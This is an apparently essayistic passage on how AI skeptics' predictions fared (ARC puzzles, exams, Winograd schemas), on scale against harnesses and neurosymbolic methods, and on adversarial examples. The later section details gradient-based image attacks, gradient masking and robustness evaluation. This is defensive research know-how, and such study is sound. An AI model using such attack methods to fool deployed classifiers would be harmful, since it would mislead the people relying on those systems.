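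In The Economist in June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, described questions with false premises that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless". He was describing GPT-3 and set no performance limit for later models, so their scores can't prove him right or wrong. A year later, he said in a podcast interview that the progress of these systems had shaken some of his core beliefs, because he had long assumed that machines to rival human thought were very far away.

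In 1979, Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and it could only play chess. Deep Blue wasn't a deep learning system, so this case doesn't count here, but as with the Winograd schemas, people mistakenly thought a task required general intelligence because they use general intelligence to do it.

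### Caplan's economics exams

Unlike most skeptics, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a prediction with a threshold and a deadline. After ChatGPT earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labor economics, he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would be able to get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029.

Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, 2023). Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, though several friends told him there was no new training data. His autumn 2023 midterm was a better check because it was new. He gave GPT-4 74 points out of 90 on that exam, where an A began at 50 (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

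The bet requires A's on five out of six exams, so these two A's alone don't settle it. But Caplan was badly wrong about the speed of progress, since he had allowed six years and the first A took three months.

Another economics teacher got a very different result from the same model. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 4 points out of 90 on his questions, up from zero for the older ChatGPT. He blamed "fundamental misunderstandings of basic concepts" and thought his students need not worry about being overtaken "anytime soon". A single exam is evidently a poor measure of whether a model can do undergraduate economics. If Caplan had taught that course, his bet would have looked safe in spring 2023.

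### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is the most careful attempt to build a test that models could not beat through scale alone. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of small colored input and output grids that all follow the same unstated rule, such as filling the inside of every closed loop with a second color. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce every cell of the output correctly. The puzzles rely only on things that small children know, such as what an object is, how to count and what symmetry looks like.

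Chollet expected large networks to do badly on ARC because he thought they achieved only "local" generalization. On this view, more data and parameters would let a network cover more cases, but not handle a rule absent from its training. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, and he kept the test puzzles private so that nobody could train on them. In 2019 he wrote that ARC did not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique, including deep learning. This is another claim about the present, since it covers only existing techniques, but his reasoning applies equally to larger networks of the same kind.

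For almost five years the scores supported Chollet. ARC Prize, the foundation that he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests and a contest, reports that GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and that GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 5 percent in 2024. The contest's grand prize required 85 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computation than the contest allowed. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That is about the same as the two human testers in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), who scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles. The scores refute the claim that deep learning could not solve the puzzles, but they are weaker evidence against Chollet's doubts about scale, because the later systems differed from GPT-3 in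 method as well as size.

ARC Prize released a harder second version in March 2025, on which the best models at first scored in the low single digits. Members of the public tried every puzzle, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people had solved. Each puzzle is therefore solvable by humans, though an average person wouldn't necessarily solve all of them. Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent on this version, roughly matching earlier record scores, so models took at most 16 months to pass 85 percent.

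The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which describes lessons from three trial games, has "New ideas still needed" at the top of the page. The full test followed in March 2026 with 135 games, all of which people had solved without training, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

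Its scoring differs from that of the earlier versions, so the percentages aren't comparable. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$s = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1 percent of the credit, and thinking time doesn't affect the score. At launch, the human count $h$ came from the second-best of ten first-time players. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 percent, and ARC Prize's revised figures later put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead at 0.50 percent. The scores were this low because the models finished hardly any levels, not because they finished them inefficiently. The organizers planned to stop a model at about five times the human count, and under that limit any level it finished would earn at least 4 percent.

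Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within six months. In July 2026, Alberto listed scores of 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year. Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent the same month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, the software it uses to compare all companies' models on equal terms. The model scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning between moves.

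Before the launch, ARC Prize had also hypothesized that the number of actions would still separate people from models, because a model that solved a game might need much more exploration to do it. Using OpenAI's features, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is easier to beat than the second-best of ten players, but the hypothesis was that models would need substantially more actions than people. ARC Prize reported that the hypothesis had failed for the best models but still held for brute-force methods.

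The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove it was. The games are deterministic and have a closed set of rules and goals, which makes them very different from an open-ended job. Astra was also far more expensive than human players. The 62.7 percent run cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried.

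### Claims that still stand

The claims above all concern text or small images on a screen. Predictions about physical work have held up better so far, although most are not yet due. In his 2022 letter to Musk, Marcus predicted that in 2029 no AI would be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. This is a good claim about a performance limit because it has a deadline and a recognizable task, and it has more than two years to run. Brooks's dates for a home robot have not been proved wrong either. A product on sale before 2030 would disprove them, but a laboratory demonstration this year would not be enough.

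In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot and said its staff could remotely guide it through chores it hadn't learned. A robot that depends on a remote operator wouldn't refute either prediction, even if its owner found it useful.

LeCun connects household robots with learning from few examples. In his Harvard lecture, he pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and load a dishwasher within minutes, and that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. A system that needs enormous amounts of data for each skill would struggle because every home is different. The ARC results weaken the general form of this objection, because a model that works out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people is learning quickly from experience, at least within that game, however much training it needed beforehand.

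It is less clear how far the ability extends. The Decoder also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by the developer Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with two other leading models, and gained far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this from Chollet's account of "local" generalization, although one unfamiliar game is weak evidence and Opus 5 is no longer the best model.

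The largest claim that has not been refuted is that language models will not reach human-level intelligence on their own. Marcus, LeCun and Chollet have all defended some version of it. It still stands partly because nobody has agreed on a test that would refute it, and every narrower test proposed in its place has either been passed or turned out to measure something else. Tasks in a kitchen or a house would be better tests of a performance limit, because skeptics and optimists would agree on what counts as success.

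The years in the table below run from each claim to the first result that met its threshold or, for claims without a threshold, to the first success on the published examples.

| Claim | Date | Threshold | Outcome | Years to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levesque: passing Winograd schemas would require common sense | 2011 | None fixed | Models exceeded 90% in 2019 | About 8 |
| Chollet: existing machine learning can't approach ARC (remark about the present) | November 2019 | None at first; 85% for the later prize | o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, above the contest's computing limit | 5.1 |
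| Marcus: GPT-2 fails simple story questions (remark about the present) | January 2020 | None | GPT-4 answered all nine retested prompts in March 2023 | 3.2 |
| Marcus and Davis: GPT-3 fails common-sense prompts (remark about the present) | August 2020 | None | GPT-4 answered the six published prompts in March 2023; a later GPT-3 got 50% of the longer list in 2022 | 2.6 for the six |
| LeCun: no model trained on text will learn that objects move with a pushed table | January 2022 | One kind of question | GPT-4 handled such questions in 2023 | About 1 |
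| Pinker: doubts that each larger GPT will avoid its predecessor's blunders | 2022 | None | GPT-4 answered all 15 retested prompts in March 2023 | Under 1 |
| Hofstadter: GPT-3 is clueless (remark about the present) | June 2022 | None | He changed his view of the field in 2023; no score applies | None |
| Caplan: no AI will get A's on his exams | January 2023 | Five A's in six exams by January 2029 | GPT-4 earned two A's in 2023, which alone don't meet the terms | About 0.2 to the first A |
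| ARC Prize: models will need more actions than people in ARC-AGI-3 | Before March 2026 | Human action count | GPT-6 Astra beat the median player on 96% of levels in September 2026, with OpenAI's features | About 0.5 from launch |
| Brooks: no robot for sale that can get around almost any US home | January 2018 | No expensive product before 2030 | Open | Not due |
| Marcus: no AI cook for an arbitrary kitchen | 2022 | Competent work in 2029 | Open | Not due |

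## Whether scale or other changes overtook those claims

The models that overturned these claims were mostly larger than their predecessors, but developers had also made other changes. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, used more and better-chosen data. From about 2024, companies added much more reinforcement learning on checkable problems. In this training, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful reasoning more likely. Models also began to use more computation per answer, by reasoning at length or trying repeatedly, and developers built tools and other software around them.

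Under premise 2, a change counts as scale only if the general method stays the same. Only larger pretraining runs clearly meet that condition. Better data is a borderline case. Reinforcement learning and long answers are new methods, but they also use a lot of computation, so people can disagree about whether scale produced a system that relies on them.

### Competition mathematics in 2022

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) separates three of these causes unusually well. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues continued training three sizes of PaLM, Google's general language model, on scientific papers and mathematical web pages with the formulas left intact, and called the results Minerva. They tested the models on MATH, a set of 12,000 school-level competition problems, without a calculator or any other tool. They also had Minerva solve each problem many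 times (64 times for the largest model, 256 for the others) and took the most common final answer.

| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest Minerva with voting scores 48.8 points higher than the smallest PaLM. If you enlarge the model first, size adds 7.3 points, mathematical training 24.8 and voting 16.7. If you do the mathematical training first and enlarge the model second, training adds 12.6 points and size 19.5. If you enlarge the model last, size adds 24.9 points. The contribution of size depends on the order because the larger models gained more from the same kind of data.

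Size without the mathematical training did little, since the largest PaLM got 8.8 percent. The smallest Minerva, with about a sixtieth of the parameters, got nearly three times that score by voting. The table probably understates the effect of size, because the largest Minerva had trained on 26 billion tokens of the new material and the smallest on 164 billion. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the largest as highly undertrained. To check whether the models had memorized the test, they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the middle model had solved, and found no clear bias toward the original versions.

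Majority voting works when the correct answer is the model's most likely answer, even if the model gives it less than half the time. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the correct answer on one attempt and $p_2, \dots, p_K$ the probabilities of the wrong ones. If $p_1$ is the largest, then, according to a theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025), a vote over $N$ attempts satisfies

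$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \le \sum_{k=2}^{K} \exp\left(-N d_k^2\right), \qquad d_k = \sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k}$$

Voting over repeated attempts makes a model return its most common answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time, a vote over 64 attempts is right at least 99 percent of the time. But if the 40 percent answer is wrong and the correct one has 10 percent, the vote is right less than 0.2 percent of the time.

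Minerva often found correct solutions that voting then discarded. In 256 attempts, the middle-sized model reached the right final answer at least once on 84.5 percent of the problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that it solved more than 68 percent with sound reasoning, while voting chose the right answer on only 43.4 percent. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can narrow this gap by making successful solutions more common.

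*Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 got 42.5 percent on MATH with one answer per problem. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same breakdown for GPT-4, because OpenAI has not published the model's size or training data. This leaves a gap in the evidence for premise 2, since GPT-4 overturned most of the common-sense claims about GPT-2 and GPT-3. Larger pretraining is the most likely main cause, because GPT-4 came out before the new reinforcement learning, but this is a guess.

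### A better model from a smaller training run

By 2025 the largest training run no longer produced the best model. OpenAI had typically trained each whole-numbered GPT with about 100 times more computation than the last. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-5 broke this pattern and used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less.

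Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more computation in pretraining than in later training. Then the new reinforcement learning let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could cut pretraining to $20 million without spending more on later training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

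Larger pretraining runs still improved models, although other ways of improving them were cheaper. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models from Meta, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining computation. GPT-4.5 did about as well as this trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining computation.

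GPT-5 is therefore evidence that a better model doesn't always require a bigger training run, but it is much weaker evidence against the importance of computation in general. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since the company's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without breaking them down.

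For the ARC puzzles, the strict version of premise 2 looks wrong. Several years of larger pretrained models had raised the score only to 5 percent, and o3, which passed 85 percent, combined the new reinforcement learning with heavy computation per puzzle. The results of both GPT-4 and o3 fit the claim that more computation of any kind improves performance, but that claim is much looser than premise 2.

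### One model, two scores

Tools and harnesses are the remaining candidate. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are an unusually direct test of them, because only the harness and the reasoning setting differed. With the Standard harness, as ARC Prize describes it, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit in the model's working memory.

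ARC Prize tested Astra at different levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness but varied much less with the adapter, from 96.7 to 99.9 percent. Astra scored 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to "none", and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above the best Standard result. The 99.9 percent run also cost less than the 62.7 percent run.

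OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness had discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a similar gap.

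ARC Prize concluded that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation now reports both scores and still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

Most of the progress on this test must have come from changes inside the models rather than from better harnesses. Infobae reports that the best score with the Standard harness rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 81.2 percent in November. That rise doesn't show whether model size, data or reinforcement learning mattered most.

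A harness can also contain the solution. ARC Prize put as much human intelligence as it could into one harness, which scored 95.3 percent on the public games in April, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. In May, a run with OpenClaw, a harness that allowed memory and code execution, scored 5.2 percent. Hand-built strategies also tend not to transfer between games. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's builders knew and 0 percent on one they didn't. The adapter used with Astra, by contrast, supplies memory but no knowledge of the games.

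### Credit for hybrid systems

Marcus has long recommended hybrid systems, known as neurosymbolic AI. Marcus (2024) made his forecast in the title, *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, and he believes it has come true. If today's best systems are networks surrounded by code, search and rules, their success doesn't refute his view that deep learning alone is insufficient.

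Marcus's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source code leaked in March 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, much of it if-then rules. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He also counts the ability to run code as symbolic AI, along with DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold and its geometry solver AlphaGeometry.

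The amount of conventional code is weak evidence, because it doesn't measure how much the code contributes. GPT-2 would presumably write poor software inside the same harness. Controlled comparisons support Marcus better. In August 2024, OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format every time. Infobae reports that training alone got it to 93 percent on the company's test, and that adding a programmed rule to block any departure from the format raised the score to 100. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes work by Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, on questions about how objects in a scene relate to one another. She says a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while one paired with a symbolic program needs a tenth as many. Both tasks are narrow, but in both the rules clearly accounted for the improvement.

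Defenders of scale can answer with *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta. Sutton (2019) argued that "general methods that leverage computation" eventually beat systems into which researchers have built their own knowledge. His first example was the computer victory over the world chess champion, which relied on massive search and dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. On this reading, researchers who write a program that searches through possible moves, or have a model try a problem 64 times, are following Sutton's recommendation and not conceding a point to Marcus.

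The defenders can add that a learned model decides when to call the tools and sometimes writes them. When ARC Prize let Astra run code on a maze game, the model wrote a maze solver, then extended it to cover combat rules and moving patrols. Without code, it created a compact algebraic notation to track objects and plan moves. Marcus could fairly call this symbol manipulation, but no programmer had given the system the game's rules.

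Sutton's admirers can claim search and the learned use of tools as support for his essay, but not the whole harness. Hundreds of handwritten if-then rules are close to what he warned against, and he told Nature in 2025, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Some systems fit both Marcus's account and Sutton's. For example, a symbolic program generated the synthetic problems that AlphaGeometry's network learned from, so Marcus can point to that program and Sutton's admirers to the computation.

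### What each side would have had to predict

Each reading can explain almost any successful system afterward, so testing them requires predictions that could have failed. To test his account, Marcus could have predicted that networks without added tools or rules would stay below a specific score on a specific test, and that adding symbolic parts would take them past it. If he had predicted that models using ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, which has no code tools, would stay below 50 percent through 2026, he would have been wrong, but he made no such forecast. He could reply that even this harness is conventional software, and that reinforcement learning relies on programs to check answers. But if that is enough to make a system a hybrid, hardly any modern model counts as deep learning alone, and his claim about deep learning alone becomes almost impossible to test. This doesn't settle whether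 he has narrowed his original objection.

The corresponding prediction for scale would have been that models would pass the same tests by a stated date through larger pretraining runs alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come close to this. Infobae recounts that in February 2026 he recalled his 2017 hypothesis that computing power, data and the length of training matter much more than clever new methods. The slow progress on the first ARC puzzles before o3 counts against the strict form of that hypothesis, although Amodei named no test or date either.

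Sutton's broader argument implies that handwritten parts should matter less as models improve. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model, and that most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks. This fits Sutton's argument, but it is one developer's account of his own product, without measurements. A proper test would run successive models with and without the handwritten parts and measure whether the gap in performance closes. ARC Prize's two harnesses come closest to this so far. The gap was 37 points for Astra in September, and in November it was 18 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 35 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These results show no clear trend, and because the adapter mainly supplies memory, even a closing gap would be little evidence about handwritten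 rules.

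## Inputs designed to cause errors

Larger models, new training methods and better harnesses have all raised scores on fixed tests, but claims about the rare failures that attackers can find need a different kind of evidence. Researchers have measured performance under attack for longest in image classifiers, and the most striking failure of a strong system comes from the board game Go.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In 2018 Marcus listed the ease of fooling networks among deep learning's problems, but he gave no failure rate, so his remark was only a weak claim about rare cases. Later studies measured that rate for image classifiers.

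### How an attacker alters an image

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under the usual rules, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, or about 3 percent of the range. Papers write this limit as 8/255.

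An attacker who knows the network's parameters can turn gradient descent around, leaving the parameters alone and changing the pixels so that the loss rises. The standard method starts with a small random change $\delta$ to the image $x$, whose correct label is $y$, and repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{proj}_S\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

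The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ shows whether raising or lowering each color value would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it. The projection onto $S$, the set of allowed changes, then cuts any change larger than 8 back to 8. On RobustBench's leaderboard for defenses, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a network with ordinary training classified 94.78 percent of unaltered test images correctly and 0.00 percent of attacked ones.

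The main defense is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2017. It runs the attack during training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the most damaging allowed change to each training image, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters so that the network does well despite that change. In practice the inner search is approximate. Researchers commonly take ten attack steps per image, which makes each round of training use about nine times as much computation as usual, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

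Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. It is an average of worst cases, because the images are a fixed sample but the attacker chooses the change to each. A prediction about robust accuracy that includes a date is a strong tail claim. A better attack could lower a published figure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that such figures are only upper bounds, because nobody can try every allowed change.

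### Why defenses looked better than they were

For years many published robustness figures were far too high. Researchers tested their own defenses with existing attacks, and some defenses blocked those attacks without making the network any more robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, describes a typical case called gradient masking. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them with a smooth approximation of it. The guidelines therefore recommend designing an attack against each defense, and describe testing with unadapted attacks as "of very limited utility".

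Designing a new attack for every defense takes a lot of work. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs the same way on every model and doesn't rely on gradients alone. They used it to retest more than 50 defended models. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that in all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. In its ranking from late 2020, four published defenses had robust accuracy of 1.35 percent or less.

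Some new defenses still turn out to be weaker than they first seem. In 2024 a defense called "ensemble everything everywhere", which combined predictions from several layers of a network at several noisy resolutions, seemed to classify 62 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) cut that to 11 percent with standard adaptive attacks. Attackers also make mistakes, and an earlier version of this evaluation had a bug, later corrected, that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

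This history justifies some suspicion of any single report that a defense works, but not dismissing all such reports. After years of attempts to break adversarial training, models trained with it still have accuracy well above zero under attack.

### Robust accuracy from 2018 to 2024

The table shows how the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen under the 8/255 limit.

| Date | What was new | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
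|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network with extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images and a modified architecture | About 93% | 71.07% |
| April 2024 | A larger and better-planned training run | 93.68% | 73.71% |
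| June 2024 | A filter added after training | 93.60% | 75.28% |

The error rate under attack fell from 56 to 25 percent, so a claim that networks would make no progress against attackers would have been wrong. But the best ordinary classifiers have an error rate of only 0.5 percent on CIFAR-10 when they are not under attack. Progress also slowed. Accuracy under attack rose by about 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 entries and by fewer than 10 after that. The best results are lower on harder datasets, at 44.78 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12 percent on ImageNet, even though the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much on ImageNet.

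Bunzel (2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones in *VanillaBench* and notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The apparent standstill since June 2024 is weak evidence that progress has stopped, because researchers may have tried and failed or may have moved on to other problems.

There is also more reason to doubt the latest record than the one before it. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added a filter to the internal signals of the 73.71 percent network without retraining it. For each channel of features, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training images. The filter replaces any value within $\alpha\sigma$ of the mean with the mean, where $\alpha$ is adjustable. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

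The filter's output is constant inside that band, so its gradient there is zero. Zero gradients made earlier defenses look stronger than they were. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including an attack that uses no gradients, but a gain of 1.57 points is small enough that an attack designed for this filter could remove it.

### What more scale would achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether scale could close the gap. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, which they made with image generators of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic data, it reduces to

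$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. More parameters reduce the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither affects $E$. When Bartoldson and colleagues converted the remaining loss into accuracy, it came to about 90 percent. On this estimate, no amount of scale would take robust accuracy much beyond that with current methods.

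The formula also suggested that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters then beat it by about 1 point with the same amount of training computation. A larger run produced the 73.71 percent record.

Going much further looks impractical because of the computation required. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their own record run took more than $10^{21}$, so the projection extrapolates across about nine powers of ten. It is also based on one family of networks and one small dataset, and a better training method could make it irrelevant. It is decent evidence that scaling up the 2024 method won't match human performance, but much weaker evidence about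 robustness in general.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked at scale without adversarial training. They compared 36 existing vision models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks were visible changes, such as colored geometric masks, pasted objects and artistic styles, and made no use of the models' parameters. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the attacks, the fitted rate for a model trained on $x$ images was

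$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x$$

in percent. The formula gives about 36 percent for the smallest training set and 23 percent for the largest, which is a modest return on 18,000 times as much data. Ten times as many parameters went with a drop of 13.4 points. These two estimates overlap because the models with more data also tended to be larger.

How the training data was chosen mattered too. Attacks succeeded 10.3 percent of the time against the best model, DINOv2-G, and only slightly more often against models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web. Since nobody optimized these attacks against a particular model, the study is better evidence about unusual pictures than about determined attackers. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that more computation per answer helped language models resist strong attacks mainly when developers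 had already trained them for robustness.

### A geometric explanation

Salvatore and colleagues offer a reason why attacks succeed so easily. For a class such as "cat", they consider all the possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. Then they estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

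$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

$d$ is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3,072 if it spreads evenly over all 3,072 directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A region that spreads in nearly every direction comes close to almost every point, so a picture of a dog is almost always close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Most of the sampled images that the network classifies as cats look like noise to a person.

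If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension, and the 18 networks in the study followed this pattern. Even the most robust network's regions had a dimension of about 250, some 25 times that of photographs. Samples from a few of its lowest-dimensional classes began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

The correlation is persuasive, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability, since adversarial training could produce both changes. The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues measured every image the network would accept but only the photographs that people have taken. People would also accept drawings, odd colors and cats covered in faint static, so the set of images that look like cats to a person must have more than 10 dimensions, though presumably far fewer than 3,060.

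### What the theorems assume

Theorists have proved several results that could explain the slow progress. Each concerns a simplified world, and they differ on whether scale would help.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can require more data than ordinary learning. They considered two classes whose inputs are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions around centers on opposite sides of the origin. At a suitable noise level, one training example is enough to classify new inputs with 99 percent accuracy. If an attacker can shift each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

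The proof depends on the data forming bell-shaped clouds. Schmidt and colleagues also analyzed data in which every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$, where rounding the altered values removes the need for extra examples. Real photographs match neither case exactly. If they are closer to the bell-shaped clouds, more data should eventually help, which fits the gains from extra and synthetic images in the table.

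Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, also in 2018, described a world in which more data would not help. Each input has one strong feature that gives the right class with probability $p$, and many weak features that each lean very slightly toward the right class. Averaging the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy, but an attacker can make all of them lean the other way with tiny changes. Any classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is its error rate) then has

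$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

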